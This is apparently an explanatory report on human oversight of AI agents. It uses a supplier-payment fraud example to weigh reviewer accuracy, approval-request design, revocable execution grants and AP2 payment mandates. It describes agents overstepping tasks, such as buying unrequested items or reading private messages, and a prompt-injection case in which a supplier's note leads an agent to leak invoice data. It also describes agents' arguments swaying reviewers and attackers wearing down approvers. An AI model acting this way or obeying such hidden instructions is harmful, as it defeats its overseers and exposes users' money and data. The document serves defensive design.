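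The study has limits. Anthropic tested its own product and had a commercial interest in the result. The testers weren't working on their own code, so a careless approval had no consequences for them. Anthropic also doesn't report how often they refused harmless commands, and someone who refused everything would have scored 100%.

Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, Anthropic also found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of sessions in auto mode. These users had real work to lose. However, they had chosen their own mode, and a model graded the harm. Anthropic's advice to review high-stakes changes personally still applies. When it launched auto mode, Anthropic wrote that switching to it was "arguably a regression" for anyone who carefully approved every action.

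The programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2026) agreed that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but pointed out that it still missed 11% of the dangerous commands. He wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's separate claim that auto mode stops hostile instructions hidden in web pages and files. He preferred to keep agents away from data and tools that could do harm.

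### Reviewers in other experiments

People did much better in an independent experiment. In Yan (2026), *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, 113 people who don't work in software supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. The agent proposed 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the task, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

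One group reviewed all 18 actions one at a time and blocked an average of 59.6% of the seven that should have been blocked. A second group reviewed only ten, because a model had already allowed eight harmless actions, and blocked 53.9% of the seven. Removing almost half of the requests therefore didn't make people noticeably more careful, although 18 requests may be too few to tire anyone.

Several differences could explain why these people caught far more than Anthropic's testers did. They read plain-language descriptions instead of commands, and more than a third of the actions were improper, so they had reason to stay alert. The actions were also milder. Most people approved an unrequested call to the airport, which a real user might not mind either.

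A third group wrote rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They blocked only about 40% of the improper actions. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the improper actions they were asked about. A company that sets its agent to "ask" about every new bank account also just postpones the decision, and a busy clerk may make a worse one.

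More time and skill seem to help people catch an agent's mistakes. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 programmers work with a coding agent that sometimes introduced a fault the automatic checks didn't detect. The programmers found and fixed the fault in 28 of 71 tasks. Success rose from about 17% among beginners to 57% among advanced programmers. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the fault and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it.

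In 79% of the tasks where the reviewers missed the fault, they rated their confidence that the work met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. The company therefore can't find its weak reviewers by asking them how sure they are.

### How good a reviewer has to be

Let h be the share of bad payments that a reviewer catches, and suppose for now that the reviewer never refuses a good one. A review then prevents an average loss of 40,000 × q × h, where q is the chance of fraud, and costs $20. It is better than paying at once only when

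q > 20/(h × 40,000)

With a perfect reviewer, this gives the earlier cut-off of 0.05%. A poor reviewer raises the cut-off and makes holding the payment more attractive, because many of the frauds sent for review would still go through.

| Reviewer | Share of frauds caught | Better than paying if the chance of fraud is above | Better than holding if it is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100% | 0.05% | 90% |
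| Good | 80% | 0.06% | 2.2% |
| Moderate | 50% | 0.10% | 0.9% |
| As good as Anthropic's testers | 13.6% | 0.37% | 0.52% |

The 13.6% figure comes from programming and is only an illustration, since an accounts clerk might be much better or worse at spotting a bad payment. A reviewer who misses one fraud in five barely changes the lower limit, as before, but lowers the upper limit from 90% to 2.2%. With the weakest reviewer, review is the best choice for almost no invoices.

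Before anyone has called the supplier, the $40,000 invoice has a 2% chance of being fraudulent. Sending it to a reviewer who catches 13.6% of frauds would cost an average of $711, compared with $196 for holding the payment. A company that asked for approval to be careful would therefore lose more than three times as much as if it had held the payment.

After a passed call, the chance of fraud is about 0.11% and the expected loss from paying is $43. A review costs $20, so it is worthwhile only if the reviewer would catch at least 47% of the remaining frauds. The agent should therefore ask a perfect reviewer, who would prevent the whole loss, but pay without asking the weakest reviewer in the table, who would prevent less than $6 of it.

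Even 47% may be hard to reach at this stage, because a phone call has already failed to catch these frauds. A reviewer who sees "supplier confirmed by phone" will probably believe it. In Anthropic's results, the testers' misses also overlapped with auto mode's. They caught 15% of the commands it blocked but only 5% of those it missed. The company should therefore measure h on the kind of case that will reach the reviewer.

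Wrong refusals further reduce the value of review. People in Yan's first group blocked 59.6% of improper actions, but they also blocked about 6% of the actions the task required. At those rates, a review after a passed call would prevent $26 of fraud but cost $20 in staff time and $12 in delays to genuine suppliers. The $15 second check from the earlier section would be a better use of the money, provided it is independent of the first.

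### Fewer requests, and larger ones

Sending more payments to a person for approval can let more fraud through if reviewing tires them. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulates this with a reviewer who is perfectly reliable up to a fixed number of reviews. After that, each review lowers the reviewer's reliability by two percentage points, to a minimum of 20%.

Suppose the company sends 100 payments a day to such a reviewer, whose capacity is 25, and one payment is fraudulent. If the fraud is equally likely to be anywhere in the queue, the reviewer will catch it about 56% of the time. Sending only the 25 riskiest payments would be safer if they included the fraud more than 56% of the time. In Turan's test on 125 actions by coding agents, sending every action to this reviewer let 57% of the dangerous ones through, while sending 64% of the actions let 42% of the dangerous ones through.

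This result follows from the assumed fatigue, which Turan did not measure in people. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026), another simulation of tired reviewers, adds that fewer prompts help "only if the prompts that remain are the ones that matter."

A fraudster can also tire the reviewer deliberately. In Turan's simulation, an attacker hid one malicious action behind 50 harmless ones. The malicious action got past the reviewer 40% of the time when the gate sent most routine actions for review, and never when the gate sent about a quarter of them. Someone posing as a supplier could try this by sending trivial requests for a week, such as a new contact name or delivery address, and then asking to change the supplier's bank account.

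AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, a page of guidance from Amazon's cloud business, recommends sorting actions by risk. The agent can read without approval, one reviewer approves low-risk changes, and payments, deletions and messages to outsiders need stricter approval. It also recommends sorting with fixed rules, because a fraudulent email could lead a language model to classify a request as low-risk. Requiring a reviewer for every low-risk change seems too cautious for the company in the example, because $20 is a lot to pay to check the correction of a misspelt street name in the supplier file.

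Some products reduce interruptions by asking the user to approve a whole plan. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) gives the coding agent Devin as an example. A plan is easier to judge than a series of commands, but the user approves it before the agent has gathered its evidence. For example, a user may approve "Pay this week's invoices" on Monday, before an email about a new bank account arrives on Tuesday. The approval should therefore cover only payments that meet the conditions in the plan, and the agent should ask for new approval for anything else.

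Some evidence supports asking partway through a task. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which 48 participants preferred confirming work at intermediate points to confirming it all at the end. For the company, this could mean one daily list of ordinary payments and a separate request for each new account. Putting the $40,000 payment in row 37 of the daily list would avoid an interruption, but the reviewer could easily miss the payment.

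A reviewer's past approvals are a poor reason to stop asking for approval. Salerno and colleagues, who interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115, warn that someone who keeps approving may be tired rather than happy with the agent's choices. A manager should decide explicitly whether to stop asking about a certain kind of payment. AWS suggests limiting such standing approvals to a specific operation and making them easy to revoke. "Pay this landlord $3,000 a month into this account" is narrow enough, but "pay known suppliers" would also cover a known supplier with a stolen identity.

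### What the request should show

Many approval requests don't give a person enough information to judge them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found 31 in which the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files. For instance, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it can authorise anything the script contains.

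*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tests how much the content of an approval request matters. In one example, a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor summary totals only. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the full invoice data into a file. The agent then asks to send the file to the auditor. The tool, the recipient and the file name all look right, so a reviewer who sees only the last step has no reason to refuse.

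Eighty volunteers each made 12 decisions, half of them about unsafe requests. They saw one of four versions, with 20 people in each group.

| What the request showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests refused | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 8.3% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 10.0% | 23 seconds |
| The details, the user's original instruction and a full log | 32.5% | 12.5% | 39 seconds |
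| The same facts, arranged to show the combined effect | 24.2% | 14.2% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from adding information. The last version added no facts, but put the user's instruction first and connected the earlier steps to the pending one in a sentence. For the auditor's file, that sentence explained that the attachment was built from raw invoice rows and that sending it would give the auditor those rows. The reviewer still had to notice that the user had forbidden this.

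The benefit of that last step is uncertain. After adjustment, the rate of unsafe approvals was 7.9 percentage points lower than with the log, but the data were compatible with a difference from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher. The new layout made no difference when a violation depended on several linked steps: each group approved 7 of 30 such requests. The accuracy of a statement of consequences also depends on the software that writes it. Hossain and colleagues' monitor missed about 11% of violations in a separate test, and reviewers would have seen no warning of those.

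At the invoice's costs, including $200 for each genuine payment refused, reviewers who saw the short description would be worth using only when the chance of fraud was between 0.20% and 0.74%. For those who saw the last version, the range would be wider, from 0.16% to 1.5%. The invoice falls outside both ranges, with a 2% chance of fraud before the call and 0.11% after it. These reviewers were volunteers who spent about half a minute on each decision. In a $20 review, a clerk who earns $40 an hour could spend half an hour, and should be able to look beyond what is on the screen.

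For the supplier payment, a useful request might look like this if nobody had yet made the call:

| Part of the request | Content |
|---|---|
| Exact action | Pay $40,000 for invoice 2291 to the account ending 4471, which the company has never paid before |
| Company rule | "Verify any change of bank details before paying." |
| Established, with sources | The order and delivery match the invoice (purchasing system, 9:10 today); nobody has paid it (ledger, 9:12 today) |
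| Missing | No confirmation of the new account from the number on file; the only source for the account is an email received on Monday |
| Combined effect | The payment would send $40,000 to an account known only from that email |
| What cannot be undone | The bank may be unable to recover the money |
| Cost of waiting | A late fee applies after Friday |
| Choices | Have someone call the supplier, hold the payment, reject the new account, or pay and record the reason |

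Software should fill in the action, the times and the sources from the company's records. If the agent fills them in, a mistake in its reasoning will appear on the screen as a fact. The missing item should stand out at least as much as the completed ones. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, most participants accepted the faulty code after it had passed its automatic checks. A row of green ticks above the $40,000 payment could reassure a clerk in the same way, even if none of them concerned the account.

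Recommendations differ on whether to show reviewers the agent's reasoning. AWS recommends including it to give them enough context. Hossain and colleagues base their display on a separate record that never relies on the agent's account of what it did. Their approach seems safer for payments, since Khatchadourian's test showed that an agent's arguments could sway a reviewing model, and people can be swayed too. The company could still make the reasoning available below the evidence, marked as the agent's claim, for reviewers who can't see why the agent proposed the payment.

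The reviewer's options should also distinguish refusing one action from refusing the whole approach, as Salerno and colleagues recommend. If the clerk only presses "no", the agent may try the same account tomorrow or split the payment into four. An option to "Reject the new account" rules out both. AWS advises setting a time limit for a response, passing the request to another reviewer when it expires, and normally blocking the action if nobody responds. Holding the invoice over a long weekend might cost $200, while paying it without a response might cost $40,000.

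### Second reviewers, and the authority to refuse

Two independent reviewers who each catch 60% of frauds together catch 84% (1 − 0.4²). If each catches only 13.6%, together they catch just 25%, so adding a second reviewer does little to make up for a bad approval request.

The second reviewer often sees the first one's approval and may take it as a reason not to look closely. The first may be less careful because someone else will check. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that current agents undermine the people who oversee them, and suggests having reviewers record their own view before they see the agent's recommendation. The company could also have the second reviewer record a view before seeing the first reviewer's decision.

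Splitting the work between two people would help more than having both do the same check. One could call the supplier and write down what they heard, and the other could check the number dialled against the file's history before releasing the money.

Reviewers also need the knowledge to recognise a bad payment and the freedom to stop it. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that nobody who benefits from an approval should give it, and that employers remove targets that discourage scrutiny. A clerk whose bonus depends on paying invoices within two days has a reason to approve the $40,000 payment. So does a junior employee who expects the purchasing manager to complain whenever a supplier has to wait.

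The company could test its reviewers by planting known errors among the requests, as Mitchell and colleagues also propose. For example, it might create 50 false changes of bank details over a year, using accounts that the payment system will never pay. If reviewers caught 30, the company could estimate h at 60%, with a range of about 46% to 72%. This estimate is imprecise, but far better than assuming that reviewers catch every error. The company should also measure how often reviewers stop genuine payments.

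Planted errors might make people more attentive for a while. Dissanayake and colleagues found that programmers caught 12 of 24 hidden faults when the previous task had a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The numbers are small, and the two conditions used different tasks, although the gap remained after the researchers adjusted for this. If the effect is real, planting one error a year would do little to keep people alert.

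Such tests are also a form of workplace surveillance, as Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge, and managers could use the results to punish people. Staff who fear punishment may focus on spotting the tests. It would be fairer to tell them that some errors are planted, and to treat a run of misses first as a sign that the workload or the request needs changing.

Mitchell and colleagues also worry that, over years, people who only approve an agent's work may lose the skill to do it themselves, and that new staff may never acquire it. They suggest regular practice without the agent. In an accounts department, clerks could process a few changed accounts from start to finish each month, including the phone call. Critics reply that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues answer that a search engine only returns results to evaluate, whereas people must authorise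 an agent's actions while its plan is still running. Their evidence about agents in particular is still early, but the practice would take little time.

### Reasons to ask a person that do not depend on accuracy

Human approval is for more than detecting errors, so asking a person may still be worthwhile if a reviewing model catches more bad actions than a person does.

One reason to ask a person is accountability. When $40,000 goes missing, the company's owners can ask the finance director why she approved the payment, and she can explain, apologise or lose her job. A model can produce an explanation but can't bear any of the consequences. This argument supports making someone answerable for the system, but not necessarily making someone approve each payment. A clerk who approves 300 requests a day has no real control over them, so it would be fairer to hold the director accountable for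 the rules and the clerk only for the cases she had time to examine.

Some decisions require the principal's consent because they have no correct answer apart from what the principal wants. Yan distinguishes whether a task required an action from whether the person wanted to be asked about it. Someone may tell an agent to book a ride to the airport and still want to see the price first. A company might want to decide for itself whether to pay a supplier early during a dispute, even if a model could predict its decision.

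A click is weak evidence of consent, however, if the person barely read the request. People in Yan's third group were later asked to approve 56 improper actions that they had earlier said the agent should never take, and they approved 24 of them. They may have changed their minds after seeing the details, or they may have clicked without thinking. People in all three groups reported feeling very much in control, although the third group blocked far less than the first. Feeling in control is therefore not enough to show that the agent did what people wanted.

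Finally, people affected by a decision need someone who can reconsider it. If the agent refuses to pay a genuine supplier, the supplier should be able to reach an employee with the authority to review the evidence and release the money. Lawyers call this contestability. It is mostly a reason to have a person available after the decision, and it justifies human approval beforehand only when an appeal would come too late. A held payment can still go out next week, but if a supplier's $40,000 has gone to a thief, an appeal won't recover it.

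Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight of the AI systems it classes as high-risk. As Mitchell and colleagues summarise the Act, the people overseeing such a system must be able to watch for anomalies, intervene, and interpret, override or reverse its output. They must also be able to stay alert to *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong. An approve button alone would probably not meet these requirements. Mitchell and colleagues object that governance frameworks barely address whether overseers can realistically do all this for every decision.

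These duties do not apply yet. An amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. An agent that pays a company's suppliers probably won't count as high-risk, but one that assesses people's creditworthiness generally will.

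## Keeping an approval valid until the action runs

Suppose the supplier confirms the new account by phone on Thursday, every item on the list is in place, and a clerk approves the $40,000 payment at 4 p.m. The company sends its bank transfers in one batch at 9 a.m., so the payment waits in a queue overnight. At 6 p.m. another business warns the company that someone has been impersonating this supplier, and the fraud team opens a review. On Friday morning the program that processes the queue sends the payment because it is still marked "approved".

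The approval was reasonable when the clerk gave it. If the warning raised the chance of fraud from about 0.1% to 10% (an invented figure), paying on Friday would cost an average of $4,000 and holding the payment would cost $180. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* cites a similar case from OWASP, an organisation that publishes software-security guidance. In that case, a purchasing agent gets approval for a purchase, the user then lowers the spending limit, and the agent buys anyway because it still holds the old approval.

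A shorter queue would help, but some delay is unavoidable when people approve payments and banks process them in batches. The company therefore needs approvals that can lapse.

### An approval for one exact payment

An approval that said only "pay the supplier" would still apply if the account number changed overnight. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Intent to Execution Grant*, set out stricter rules for turning a decision into the power to act. The paper comes from a security vendor, and its procedure has five steps:

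1. The agent fills in every detail of the action, leaving nothing to choose later.
2. Software checks the action against the company's policy and evidence requirements. It labels each requirement valid, unknown, missing, expired or in conflict, and allows the action only if all are valid.
3. Software writes a release contract, which records the action, the policy versions, the evidence, the time and the reasoning behind the decision. The contract can't move money.
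4. A separate step issues an *execution grant*, which is the authority to carry out that one action once.
5. When the action is due, software checks the grant against current conditions, marks it as used and runs the action, all as one indivisible step.

In the paper's example, a treasurer asks for a transfer of up to 10,000 USDC, a digital currency tied to the dollar, to Alice. The agent proposes 7,500 with a fee of at most 25, and the grant covers exactly that. If someone changes the recipient to Bob, the grant fails. It would also fail if the amount changed to 7,600, even though the treasurer's request allowed that much.

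Software can make the comparison with a *digest*, a short code calculated from the details of the payment. Changing any detail changes the code. *A Signed Instruction Is Not Settlement* (Das, 2026) uses a digest that covers the amount, currency, recipient, payment network and purpose. The paper is an Internet-Draft, a working document submitted to the body that develops internet standards. Amounts need a fixed format, or "150" and "150.00" would produce different codes. In a batch file, every payment needs its own digest or a place in an approved list of digests, because a signature on the whole file shows only who sent it.

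The approval to pay the supplier covers invoice 2291, $40,000 and the account ending 4471. If the payment reaches the bank connection with an account ending 4417, its digest doesn't match the approved one and the payment stops. The approval is void, even if a clerk was only correcting a typing error. The supplier confirmed only 4471, so the new number needs another call and another approval. Wu and colleagues likewise treat any corrected action as a new one.

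### Facts that expire and facts to check again

Fixing the details of the payment doesn't stop other facts from changing. The company can decide in advance how to treat each one.

| Fact | What could change overnight | What to do before sending |
|---|---|---|
| Payee, account, amount and invoice | Someone edits the queued payment | Compare with the approval |
| Invoice is unpaid | A colleague pays it | Read the ledger again |
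| No dispute or fraud alert | The fraud team opens a review | Read the register again |
| Agent may make this payment | The finance director suspends the agent | Check its permission again |
| Goods arrived | Very little, unless someone returns them | Rely on the delivery record |
| Supplier confirmed the account | The supplier moves banks again | Accept the call for a set period |

Database lookups are cheap enough to repeat every time, but the phone call costs $15, so its result needs an expiry date. Suppose the chance that the supplier no longer controls the confirmed account rises by 0.01 percentage points a day, and that the company would lose the $40,000 if this happened. A new call as reliable as the first would be worth making once this added chance passed about 0.07%, after about a week. The calculation counts only the new risk because a second call would do little to catch a fraud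 that the first one missed.

Das uses a much shorter period. In the draft's example, a payment authority lasts ten seconds, so an instruction can't wait overnight and go out after the list of risky recipients has changed. A clerk can't approve payments ten seconds before they go out, but the company could use both kinds of approval. The clerk's approval on Thursday could last several days and serve as one item of evidence. On Friday at 9 a.m., software would repeat the lookups and issue a ten-second grant.

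Even when the approval is checked just before the payment is sent, there is a short time before the bank accepts it. If the fraud alert arrives in that time, the money is still sent. Preventing this requires the check and the payment to happen as one step, which is possible when both are entries in the same database. An outside bank would have to verify the approval itself. Cancelling the approval after the bank has irrevocably accepted the transfer does not stop the payment.

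### One approval, one payment

Two copies of the queue program might pick up the same payment at the same moment. Even if the payment has a unique number, both copies could accept that number before either records it. Wu and colleagues require a single shared record of each grant, which can change from "issued" to "used", "expired" or "revoked" but never back. The payment fails if the fraud team revokes the grant first, but a revocation can't stop a payment that has already used the grant.

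They tested this with 32 simultaneous requests to use the same grant, and exactly one request succeeded in each of 100 trials. In another 100 trials, a request to use a grant competed with a request to revoke it, and no transfer followed a revocation.

A lost reply is harder to handle. Suppose the program sends the $40,000 and the connection to the bank drops before the bank replies. Trying again might pay the supplier twice, but giving up might leave the supplier unpaid. Das recommends recording the grant as used and the payment as pending before sending anything, then recording the payment as sent. A program that restarts after a crash reads this record first.

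In *From Evidence to Effect*, Li and colleagues add a way to recover when the program doesn't know whether an action went through. The program gives the action a fixed key and checks whether the receiver has already processed that key. If it has, the program files the receipt. If the receiver confirms that it hasn't, the program checks the permission and evidence again and resends the action with the same key. If the receiver can't confirm either, the action stays pending. This works only if the receiver, such as a bank, can look up the key and reject duplicates.

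Li and colleagues tested their system, which publishes files and code and does not handle payments, by removing one protection at a time. They ran each version on the same 120 scripted cases, which covered three agent platforms, two databases and 20 situations. In 60 of the cases, the action should have gone through.

| Protection removed | Unsafe actions | Legitimate cases handled correctly |
|---|---|---|
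| None | 0 | 60 of 60 |
| Tying the approval to one exact run of the agent | 12 | 60 of 60 |
| Noticing that a permission was withdrawn and later restored | 6 | 60 of 60 |
| Single use of the approval | 12 | 48 of 60 |
| Sorting out late or repeated status reports | 6 | 48 of 60 |
| Recovery after a lost reply | 0 | 54 of 60 |

The system repeats actions if approvals aren't limited to a single use. Removing recovery causes nothing unsafe, but some legitimate work never finishes. Two other complete designs did as well as Li and colleagues' own, so a company doesn't need their software. The counts depend on the situations the researchers scripted, and they don't show how often each fault would occur in practice.

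In the row about restored permissions, the old approval is void so that somebody has to look at the action again. Suppose the finance director suspends the agent on Thursday evening and reinstates it at 8 a.m. on Friday. A check at 9 a.m. would find that the agent has permission, but the director may not have known that a $40,000 payment was waiting.

### What should cancel an approval

Wu and colleagues cancel a grant if the action, the policy version, the evidence or the recorded context changes. Even a change that only makes the policy stricter voids every waiting grant. This is safe but can cancel grants unnecessarily. The context in their example includes the account balance and a version number for the ledger. Read literally, the rules would void the approval for the supplier's payment if a $12 stationery bill were paid from the same account. The company could avoid this by recording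 that the balance covers the payment, instead of the balance itself.

The company can estimate the cost of unnecessary cancellations. If a tenth of approved payments failed the recheck for no good reason and each needed another $20 review, the average cost would be $2 per payment. Rechecking would be worthwhile if it stopped more than one $40,000 fraud in every 20,000 payments. If each failure also delayed a genuine payment at a cost of $200, the average cost would rise to $22 per payment, and rechecking would have to stop about one fraud in every 1,800 payments.

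Cancelling only the affected approvals seems possible. In 24 live runs, Li and colleagues changed a permission while an agent's call was in progress. All 12 changes that affected the pending action blocked it. In each of the 12 runs with an unrelated change, the action went through exactly once. In the payment queue, an alert on this supplier should void this approval without affecting the landlord's rent payment.

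### Authority that shrinks when its evidence stops applying

Sometimes a change undermines more than one approval. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* proposes adjusting everything an agent may do as the evidence for trusting it changes. The principal sets an upper limit, and the agent's authority can fall below it and recover, but never exceed it.

The paper calls evidence *valid* if it is genuine and in date, and *applicable* if the conditions it depends on still hold. In its trading example, a company has tested an agent under certain assumptions about how much prices move and how easily the agent can buy and sell. A severe market disruption breaks both assumptions. The agent's model, tools and strategy haven't changed, and the test results are still genuine, but they apply to a calmer market. Under one possible policy, the agent may no longer trade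 with real money, but it may still analyse, recommend, and propose simulated orders below $1,000 for a person to approve. A trader who tolerates more risk could set a different policy for the same evidence.

An agent's authority can change while an approved order is waiting in a queue. The proposal therefore gives that authority a version number, called an *epoch*, which goes up with every change. Suppose the system approves an order under epoch 41, and new evidence then reduces the agent's trading limit, which starts epoch 42. The program that sends orders rejects the order, even though nobody has edited the policy. The trading prototype keeps one number for all of an agent's authority, so a change to one limit also voids unrelated orders in the queue.

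In the supplier payment example, evidence can be valid but no longer applicable. Suppose the fraud team discovers that someone replaced the supplier's phone number on file last month. Thursday's note is still an accurate record of a call, but it no longer shows that the supplier confirmed anything. An expiry date would not help, because the note is only a day old. The company needs to link the phone number to every approval that relied on it, so that those approvals are all cancelled if the number comes into doubt.

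The same reasoning applies to the agent itself. After the vendor replaces the underlying model, the company could let the agent propose payments but not send them until it passes its test again.

### What the program that sends the payment can see

These rules work only if the program that sends the payment has access to the facts that could cancel it. Li and colleagues prove a simple result, which they call *observation sufficiency*, that a decision-maker has enough information exactly when situations that look the same to it always call for the same decision. Zhao and colleagues' proof about customers with the same name, described earlier, uses similar reasoning.

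On Friday morning, the queued payment looks the same whether or not the fraud team has opened a review. A program that sees only the queue has to treat both cases the same way. If they were equally common, it would be right half the time on average, however well it reasoned. Information that was sufficient when the clerk looked at 4 p.m. can be insufficient the next morning if an alert has appeared since.

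Li and colleagues then made three comparisons to separate the effects of information, presentation and enforcement. The agents had to decide whether to publish shared work whose contributors might have lost their permission.

- **Information.** Agents without the permission records succeeded in none of 32 cases. With the raw records they succeeded in all 32. None is fewer than guessing should achieve if the cases were balanced, so success probably required more than a correct yes or no.
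- **Presentation.** Arranging the same facts in a structured form made no difference to that result. In a separate test with 16 situations where publishing was not allowed, the agents proposed it nine times with raw records and six times with structured ones. But the models reacted in opposite ways. DeepSeek went from eight unsafe proposals in eight situations to none, although it gave no definite answer in seven of them. GPT-5.4 Nano went from one to six.
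- **Enforcement.** The researchers passed the 32 saved answers from the structured version through a gate that checked current permissions. The gate blocked all six unsafe proposals and carried out all 12 valid ones. In the other four situations where publishing was allowed, the model had not made a valid proposal, so there was nothing for the gate to carry out.

The samples are small, but the results suggest that the company should first connect the payment queue to the fraud register, then put a gate in front of the bank. Rewording what the agent reads should come last, since its effect may reverse with the next model.

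### A record of what was known and who decided

If the $40,000 does go missing, the company will need to know what information the clerk and the software had when they approved the payment. The supplier file won't show this if someone has changed it since, so the record has to preserve the evidence as it was at the time.

Das recommends logging the approval's identifier, the payment's digest, the time of use and the bank's reference together, and warns that a log of the model's prompt is no substitute. These items show which payment went out, but not why. The release contract that Wu and colleagues propose adds the policy versions, the evidence and the reasoning, in a form a second program can check. For the supplier's payment, the record should also name the clerk who approved it, the colleague who made the call and the number they dialled. It should include the results of the 9 a.m. lookups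 and cover refusals as well as payments.

Das also wants each approval to list everyone whose consent it needed. If the policy requires two people's consent and one withdraws it before 9 a.m., the payment fails.

Wu and colleagues admit that checking the reasoning shows only that the decision follows from the recorded facts, not that the facts are true. They call a piece of evidence "valid" if it meets a stated requirement. If a fraudulent change had passed the phone call, the digest would still match, the grant would be fresh and unused, and a second program would confirm every step.

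### When a check fails or nobody can make it

A failed recheck can leave a job half done. Suppose the agent saved the new account in the supplier file on Thursday and the fraud alert stopped the $40,000 payment on Friday. Next month's payment could still go to that account because it is now in the file. The company should mark the saved account as unusable until a payment to it has passed every check, or save it only after the recheck. It should also cancel any notice telling the supplier that the money is on its way.

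Sometimes the recheck gives no answer because the fraud register is offline or nobody picks up the phone. None of the proposals counts a missing answer as approval. Wu and colleagues label the fact unknown, which blocks the action. Das forbids sending a payment after a timeout. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* lets a checkpoint rely on a recent copy of the authority record for a limited time. After that, the checkpoint must refuse the action or seek a completely new authorisation.

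If the program refuses to pay an invoice at 9 a.m. because the register is down, and the invoice is due that evening, it can try again every few minutes using almost no resources. If the register is still down at 3 p.m., a person can phone the fraud team and record the answer. For a $40 refund, an hour-old copy of the register is probably good enough. If a fact becomes impossible to check, for example because the supplier has closed and its number no longer works, the approval should end. A person should then decide what other evidence would be enough, such as written confirmation from the supplier's administrator.

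The company should settle these exceptions before an outage. If every payment went through whenever the register was offline, a fraudster would have a reason to take it offline.

### What the researchers have tested

None of the four proposals has evidence from a live payment system.

| Proposal | Tested | Specified but not tested |
|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | One kind of transfer in a small program: 34 decisions, 15 checks on grants and the simultaneous requests | Use with a real bank, other kinds of action, versions built by independent teams |
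| Li and colleagues | Scripted cases on three agent platforms and live runs on two, for files and code | Payments |
| *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* | A trading prototype that rejects out-of-date orders before they reach a simulated broker | Stronger guarantees with outside providers, uses other than trading |
| Das | Nothing reported | The whole design, including a target of 1 to 10 milliseconds of added delay for routine payments |

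Wu and colleagues' program matched the expected result in every reported test, but the same team wrote the program, the checker and the expected results. The tests were still useful during development, when the program and the checker classified a payment with no recipient differently.

A company can test its own queue without adopting any of these designs. In a copy of the payment system, it can approve a payment, put the supplier under fraud review and check whether the payment still goes out. It can then repeat the test with a changed account number, a suspended agent, a register that doesn't respond and a bank connection that fails just after the payment goes out.

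## Payments: mandates, network rules and liability

A company can test its own payment queue because it controls the agent, the queue and the rules, but a traveller who asks an agent to book a flight controls much less. The airline, card issuer, card network and agent's provider all take part in the purchase, and each needs to know what the traveller approved. Industry groups are now writing common formats for recording that approval. If the purchase is a mistake, payment laws that mostly predate AI agents determine who bears the loss.

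### Who decides what in AP2

One of these formats is the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google created. According to Help Net Security's *FIDO Alliance wants to keep AI agents from going rogue* (2026), Google has contributed it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that sets authentication standards. Members from Mastercard and Visa chair the working group that will develop it. The Paypers' *Google donates the Agent Payments Protocol to FIDO Alliance* notes that version 0.2, which added purchases made while the user is away, still has a pre-release number.

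The specification, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, divides a purchase among five roles. One firm may hold several of them.

| Role | Job | For a flight, this might be |
|---|---|---|
| Shopping agent | Finds the product and puts the purchase together | The traveller's AI agent |
| Trusted surface | Shows the user what they are approving and obtains their consent | A screen in a banking app |
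| Credential provider | Supplies a means of payment limited to this purchase | A digital wallet |
| Merchant | Sets out the items and price, and fulfils the order | The airline |
| Merchant payment processor | Processes the payment | The airline's payment company |

A language model may take part in any role except the trusted surface, but the checks in every role must run in ordinary code that gives the same answer every time. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* requires this because it assumes nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, in which hidden text gives an agent new instructions. It therefore treats every agent, including the user's own, as a possible attacker.

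AP2 uses two kinds of mandate to record what the user approved. A *checkout mandate* covers what the agent may buy, and goes to the merchant. A *payment mandate* covers how much the agent may pay, to whom and by what means, and goes to the credential provider and sometimes to the card network. Either kind can be *closed*, covering one finished purchase, or *open*, setting limits on a purchase nobody has put together yet.

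If the user is present, the agent chooses items for a basket and the merchant signs the resulting checkout. The trusted surface shows the user the items and the price, and the user makes the final decision by approving two closed mandates.

If the user is going to be absent, the purchase takes longer:

1. The agent repeats back what it thinks the user wants and drafts two open mandates with the limits.
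2. The user reads them on the trusted surface, confirms with a fingerprint or something similar, and leaves.
3. The agent searches, picks a product and gets a signed checkout from the merchant.
4. The agent signs two closed mandates for that checkout with its own key, which the open mandates name.
5. The agent sends the open and closed mandates together to the parties that check them.

| | User present | User absent |
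|---|---|---|
| Who approves the finished purchase | The user | The agent |
| What the merchant checks | The checkout mandate matches the checkout it signed | The same, and the checkout is within every limit the user set |
| What the credential provider checks | The payment mandate is genuine and unaltered | The same, and the payment is within every limit the user set |
| What the payment processor checks | The means of payment is for this checkout | The same |

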